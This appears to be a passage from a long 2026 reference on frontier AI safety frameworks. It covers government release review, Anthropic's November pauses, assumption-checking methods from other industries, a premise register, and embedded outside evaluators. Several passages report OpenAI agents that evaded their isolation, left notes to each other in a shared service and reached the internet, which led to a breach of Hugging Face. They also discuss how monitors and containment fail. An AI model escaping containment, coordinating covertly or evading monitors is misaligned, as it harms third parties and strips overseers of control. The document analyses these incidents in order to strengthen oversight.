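A company may keep its promises and still not control a release. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary framework for examining leading models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and the government would oversee who those partners were, according to Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*.

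Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the framework disclaimed any licensing requirement. It reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

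The June order made Anthropic more restrictive than it had decided to be, so it did not force the company to break a safety promise. The order could even have made up for a trigger that failed to fire. But a government that can stop a release may also be able to press for one, or ask for a version with fewer safeguards for its own agencies. Anthropic's policy includes scenarios about competitors but none about such a request. The government also has a say over trusted partners, so a company whose main safeguard is a short list of vetted users, as it was for Mythos Preview, no longer has sole control of that safeguard.

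Outsiders have little basis for judging how the government will use these powers. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). With a company's safety framework, the public can at least read what the company says it will do.

### What Anthropic paused in November

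On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several acts of restraint, which some reports treated as one. They were separate:

- **General release.** Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that block misuse. It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
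- **Internal use.** It had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring.
- **Pretraining.** It had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.
- **Research use.** It would experiment with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models.

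The six-week delay in the headlines applies only to pretraining. The pause on releases has no fixed end. Neither measure affects the Claude models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes of the pretraining delay in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required any of this. For known weapons, Anthropic must maintain or improve its existing classifiers, but the policy does not require better ones for a more capable model. Crossing the research threshold in November required Anthropic to work on security and alignment, but not to delay training in the meantime. The competitor scenarios did not clearly apply either. Amodei called the pretraining delay proactive and said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it.

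This was real caution, and it seems to have required some sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. At the doubled pace of progress, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. Nolan reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. The reassignments are stronger evidence of caution than the delay, because a company could announce a delay it had planned anyway, but moving that many people would take a lot of work away from building its models.

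Outsiders still cannot tell how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for their later training. Another replied that employees would expose a deception this public. Their willingness to speak out would offer some protection, but they may disagree about what counts as a pause.

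The decision also complicates the argument for dropping the promise in February. Anthropic had warned that pausing alone would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Yet in November it found that it could manage a short pause. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although such a brief movement is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks in August. Short unilateral pauses are evidently possible, at least when the companies' leaders want them, so a promise of a short pause might have been realistic even if a promise of an indefinite one was not.

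Discretion has an advantage over written triggers, because managers can act on doubts that no test captures. They can also respond to a weak safeguard, as Anthropic did here, whereas most triggers depend only on the model. But managers may just as easily decide to carry on. If a rival had released a much better model in November, Anthropic could have cancelled all of these delays without breaking its policy.

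Even before they fire, written triggers can prompt a company to prepare safeguards. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop the ASL-3 classifiers, which were ready when Claude Opus 4 needed them in May 2025. In November 2026 the classifiers for its next models were not ready, and the policy had set no higher standard for them to meet. Two cases cannot prove that the missing requirement caused the delay, and the later task may have been harder. But if a company decides to pause only at the last moment, its engineers have no deadline to work towards.

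Amodei now wants legislation that would stop companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Until February, Anthropic had promised something close to this unilaterally. A law would fit the company's argument that such a rule makes sense only if it also binds rivals, and the company could not rewrite it as it can its own policy. Amodei suggests that a federal AI centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Anthropic currently decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough to resume releases.

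## How can a framework be checked for assumptions that may fail?

Most of the assumptions that failed in 2026 are easy to state now. OpenAI had assumed that a model could do little harm during a test, and Anthropic had assumed that everyone who gained access to its models also went through its filters. Someone could have written down either assumption a year earlier and asked what would show it to be false. Military planners, bank supervisors and engineers have methods for doing this, most of them adopted after a disaster. AI companies' frameworks contain few such methods.

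### What twelve frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

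| Scores (%) | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |
| Median of all twelve | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But copying would help little with finding unknown kinds of risk, where every company scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a deliberate search for dangers outside its existing categories. No company clearly committed to using its red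 teams' findings to revise its account of how harm could occur.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are ambitious, as Stelling and colleagues say. They also read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a thin document can score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. The criteria also give credit for making a commitment, whether or not it is sound. A company could get full marks for defining a capability threshold that was far too high, so a framework could score 100% and still rest on a false assumption.

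Anthropic's 34% score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. Version 3 would probably gain marks for requiring each Risk Report to explain how the company chose which threats to consider, and lose some for dropping the promise to pause.

### Four methods from other fields

**Assumption-based planning** comes from RAND, which developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army was planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends into a likely future, and that works badly when the trends break. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from an existing plan and take it through five steps:

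1. List the assumptions the plan depends on. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Look for plausible events that would break each assumption within the planning period.
3. Set a "signpost", an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more vulnerable.
4. Choose "shaping actions" to keep the assumption true, or to hasten its failure if that would be welcome.
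5. Choose "hedging actions" to prepare for its failure. Planners suppose that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

In the later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that survive the first two steps "load-bearing, vulnerable" ones. The signpost is the hard part, because it has to be unambiguous and "not the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead". That condition comes from military intelligence, but it applies just as well to a model that recognises when someone is testing it.

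The Army used the method in planning its doctrine and personnel. RAND researchers later applied it to a civilian debate in Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues' *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* recommends it to non-military agencies. It is unclear whether the method prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, so they ask instead whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because planners might also like a method that didn't test their favourite assumptions.

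In **reverse stress testing**, a bank's managers first define what would count as the bank's failure, then work out which combinations of losses and withdrawals would cause it. They judge how plausible each combination is, and change the business or prepare for the worst of them. In an ordinary stress test, they start with a bad event, such as a fall in house prices, and work out whether the bank would survive it. Britain's Financial Services Authority announced in December 2009 that it would require reverse stress tests, after a crisis more severe than the scenarios in many banks' ordinary tests.

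Reverse stress testing starts from a failure, so nobody can pass by picking a comfortable scenario. Suppose Anthropic's staff had started from "an amateur got help with a weapon from Claude and no filter stopped it". They would soon have needed a list of everyone who could use Claude without the filter, and that list should have included the contractors' platforms. But managers can still dismiss the events leading to the failure as far-fetched. US guidance from 2012 described reverse stress testing for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, a group that included Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

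**Management of change** comes from the chemical industry. In 1974 workers at Flixborough in England replaced a damaged reactor with a temporary bypass pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people. Since 1992 an American safety standard has required plants that handle very dangerous chemicals to review any change other than a like-for-like replacement. Before making the change, the plant must record the technical reason for it, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must approve it. The plant must also train affected staff before restarting the process.

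This works only when people recognise that something counts as a change. In 1998 a power cut left equipment at a refinery in Washington state in an unusual condition, and staff improvised a response without a review. Six workers died in the resulting fire. The US Chemical Safety Board afterwards urged companies to use the procedure for abnormal situations as well as for new equipment. For an AI company, the equivalent changes would include new tools for an old model, a larger team of agents, or a test with the filters off. AISI, for example, used internet access that it had judged safe with weaker models, and nobody logged this as a change.

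**Post-Fukushima stress tests** addressed a different weakness, the use of low probabilities as a reason not to prepare. In 2011 and 2012, European regulators required nuclear operators to assume that their safety systems failed one after another, however unlikely that was. Operators had to report how long they would have before the fuel was damaged, and at what point a slightly worse event would suddenly have much worse effects. Teams from other countries then reviewed the results.

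American regulators also ordered nuclear plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. Plants now keep portable pumps and generators in protected places, and depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more within a day. This equipment is useful whatever cut the power, so operators do not have to predict the cause. However, it has been shown to work mostly in drills, and someone would still have to reach it and connect it during a disaster.

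### A register of six premises

The register below is an illustration made for this reference, and no company uses it. Its premises and signposts follow assumption-based planning. Reverse stress testing, which means asking how a catastrophe could happen without setting off any trigger, helps to find the premises. The fallbacks in the last column are modeled on the portable generators, so each is meant to work even if no one notices a warning first.

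| Premise | Trigger that depends on it | Observation that would show it failing | Who watches | Fallback that needs no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: dangerous ability needs a large training run | Legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations | A model below the line matches the best model above it | A regulator that can demand training records | Basic tests and incident reports for every major model from a large developer |
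| Tests: a dangerous model scores higher than a safe one | Capability thresholds | Leading models score above 90%, or two reasonable setups give results on opposite sides of the mark | An outside assessor who can rerun the tests | Every new model keeps at least the safeguards of the one before |
| Release: serious harm comes only after deployment | Assessments before release | An agent in training or testing reaches a system outside its task | Security staff who can stop a run | Test machines with no connection to the internet and no live passwords |
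| Routes: everyone who reaches the model meets its filters | Filters tied to a capability threshold | A harmless dummy request that a filter should block gets an answer, or a route stops sending logs | A team that does not run the products | A filter on the servers that run the model, which product settings cannot turn off |
| Scope: the listed harms and single-model tests cover the danger | Tracked Categories and Critical Capability Levels | A near miss fits no category, or a team of agents succeeds where one agent fails | A panel from outside the company | Limits on how many agents can work together and what they can alter |
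| Time: a review ends before models reach the next level of danger | Scheduled Risk Reports and alert thresholds | Capability rises further between two reviews than the alert margin allows | An assessor with access to unreleased models | A fixed wait between training a model and using it in research |

Whoever watches the assumption in each row should have little to gain from reporting that it still holds. Management of change also requires anyone who connects a model to something new, or gives a new group of people access, to recheck the rows that the change affects.

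The dummy request takes the least effort of these measures. If Anthropic had sent one through every route each week, the gap on the contractors' platforms would probably have lasted days instead of eleven months. Other measures have larger drawbacks. A filter that nobody can switch off will hinder biologists with good reasons to ask, and red teams who need to see what a model can do without it. A wait before research use slows the company down even when the model is harmless.

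### Would it have caught the Hugging Face breach?

With the release row, OpenAI would have had a warning well before July, because its agents first reached the internet without permission at least 46 days before the break-in. The agents left their first note to each other about two weeks before that, but it would have been a poorer signpost because they left it in a shared service they had a legitimate reason to use.

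This test is easier to pass in hindsight, since anyone who writes such a row now knows about the breach. Still, OpenAI could have written something close to it in April 2025, when it listed undermining safeguards as a research category. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. The watcher for this row therefore has to see training and testing as they happen.

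A warning alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI's staff noticed several signs before the breach and the tests continued. The register adds a named person with the authority to stop the tests. The fallback might also have failed, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and they got out through a service that connected their machines to others. Only a more complete separation would have contained them. The fallback would have worked better for Anthropic's six bad runs, which had internet access by mistake.

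Acting in May would have meant interrupting the training of several models over behaviour that had not yet hurt anyone. How often a company would face that choice depends on the rate of false alarms. With *n* harmless runs and a false-alarm rate of *α*, the expected number of false alarms is

*n* × *α*.

For the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, a detector that caught all six bad ones would give these results:

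| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 141 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,410 | 0.4% |

At the middle rate, pausing for half an hour at every false alarm would total about 70 hours, which is tolerable when thousands of runs happen in parallel. Anthropic's researchers already review about 50 cases a week by hand, and at that pace the 141 false alarms would take them three weeks. At the highest false-alarm rate, the reviews would take more than six months, and by then the researchers would probably be dismissing alarms unread. A rule about connections to unlisted machines should be nearer the top of the table, because a computer can check it without guessing what the agent intended. Signposts in the scope row, such as a near miss that fits no category, need far more interpretation.

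### Assessors inside the companies

Several rows in the register need an outside observer, and by late 2026 two companies had begun to give such observers access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides whether a finding falls into one of them.

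METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks later, omits most of the key evidence because METR had accepted a wider right for the company to redact anything non-public. METR kept the right to say that evidence was missing, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot at four companies, stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Deeper access may simply bring assessors to the material that companies most want to keep secret.

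OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports.
- **METR** is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and chooses its own priorities within that run. A test of OpenAI's monitors is also planned.
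- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine the company's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but finds the terms fall short of OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's offer. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, likewise describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

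The rules on what reviewers can publish matter as much as their access. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was also used only by OpenAI's staff, so under these terms Transluce could have warned the board about it but could not have warned Hugging Face.

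Some critics doubt that such assessors can be a check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

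METR's record is better than one would expect from this criticism. It has twice publicly criticised Anthropic's account of its research risks, most recently in its November review, but both times it agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic wanted to go ahead. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who have legal powers that METR lacks. Even with those powers, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too late. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded assessors, including how to fund them.

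A register would also give assessors some standard claims to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it, because companies seldom make standard claims that an outsider could show to be true or false. An assessor could check in a few days whether a filter works on every route to a model, but no comparable check exists for the claim that catastrophic risk is low.

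### Endless scenarios, paperwork and the case for judgement

A register of a framework's premises is less likely to miss something important than a register of failure scenarios, which are endless. A tsunami, a storm and a saboteur can all flood a generator, but a planner who has written down the premise "the generators stay dry" does not need to list all three. A framework has perhaps a dozen triggers, each with a handful of premises. It is still difficult to notice an assumption that everyone in the company shares, which is why Dewar and colleagues expect some to come to light only through reflection and study. People from another company or industry may find them sooner.

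A more serious worry is that the checks become paperwork. British planners kept their risk register up to date and still missed the pandemic that came, and a company could likewise fill in six rows each quarter without noticing the assumption that will fail. Practical tests offer some protection. A company can send a dummy request to see whether it gets through, and run a drill to see whether staff can stop a real training run. It can also count how often a signpost has changed a decision. If none has after two years, the company has probably chosen the wrong signposts.

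Anthropic's experience supports the argument that managers should be free to use their judgement. Its fixed lists of controls quickly went out of date, and in November 2026 it delayed a training run, though no rule required it to. Somebody who understands the situation can act on a concern that nobody foresaw. A fixed rule can also waste effort on a danger that has passed, or reassure people because a measurement is still below the threshold.

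Companies are harder to hold accountable when their frameworks rely on judgement instead of rules. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development, often with no clear statement of who has the final say. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the state has little to enforce if the company promised only to use its judgement. Rules also help people inside the company. In June, the OpenAI responders had no rule to cite for stopping the test.

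A company could keep most of the flexibility by letting managers stop a run or hold back a model for any reason, but requiring them to publish their reasons for continuing past a signpost and state what result would change their minds. In August, Anthropic could have said in advance how close to a doubling its estimate of research speed would have to be before it acted. Readers could then have compared that threshold with its statement that the speed had "not yet" doubled. Companies would have an incentive to choose signposts that rarely appear, since a manager who often overrides them looks careless even when each decision is right. Someone outside the company would therefore need a say in where the signposts go.
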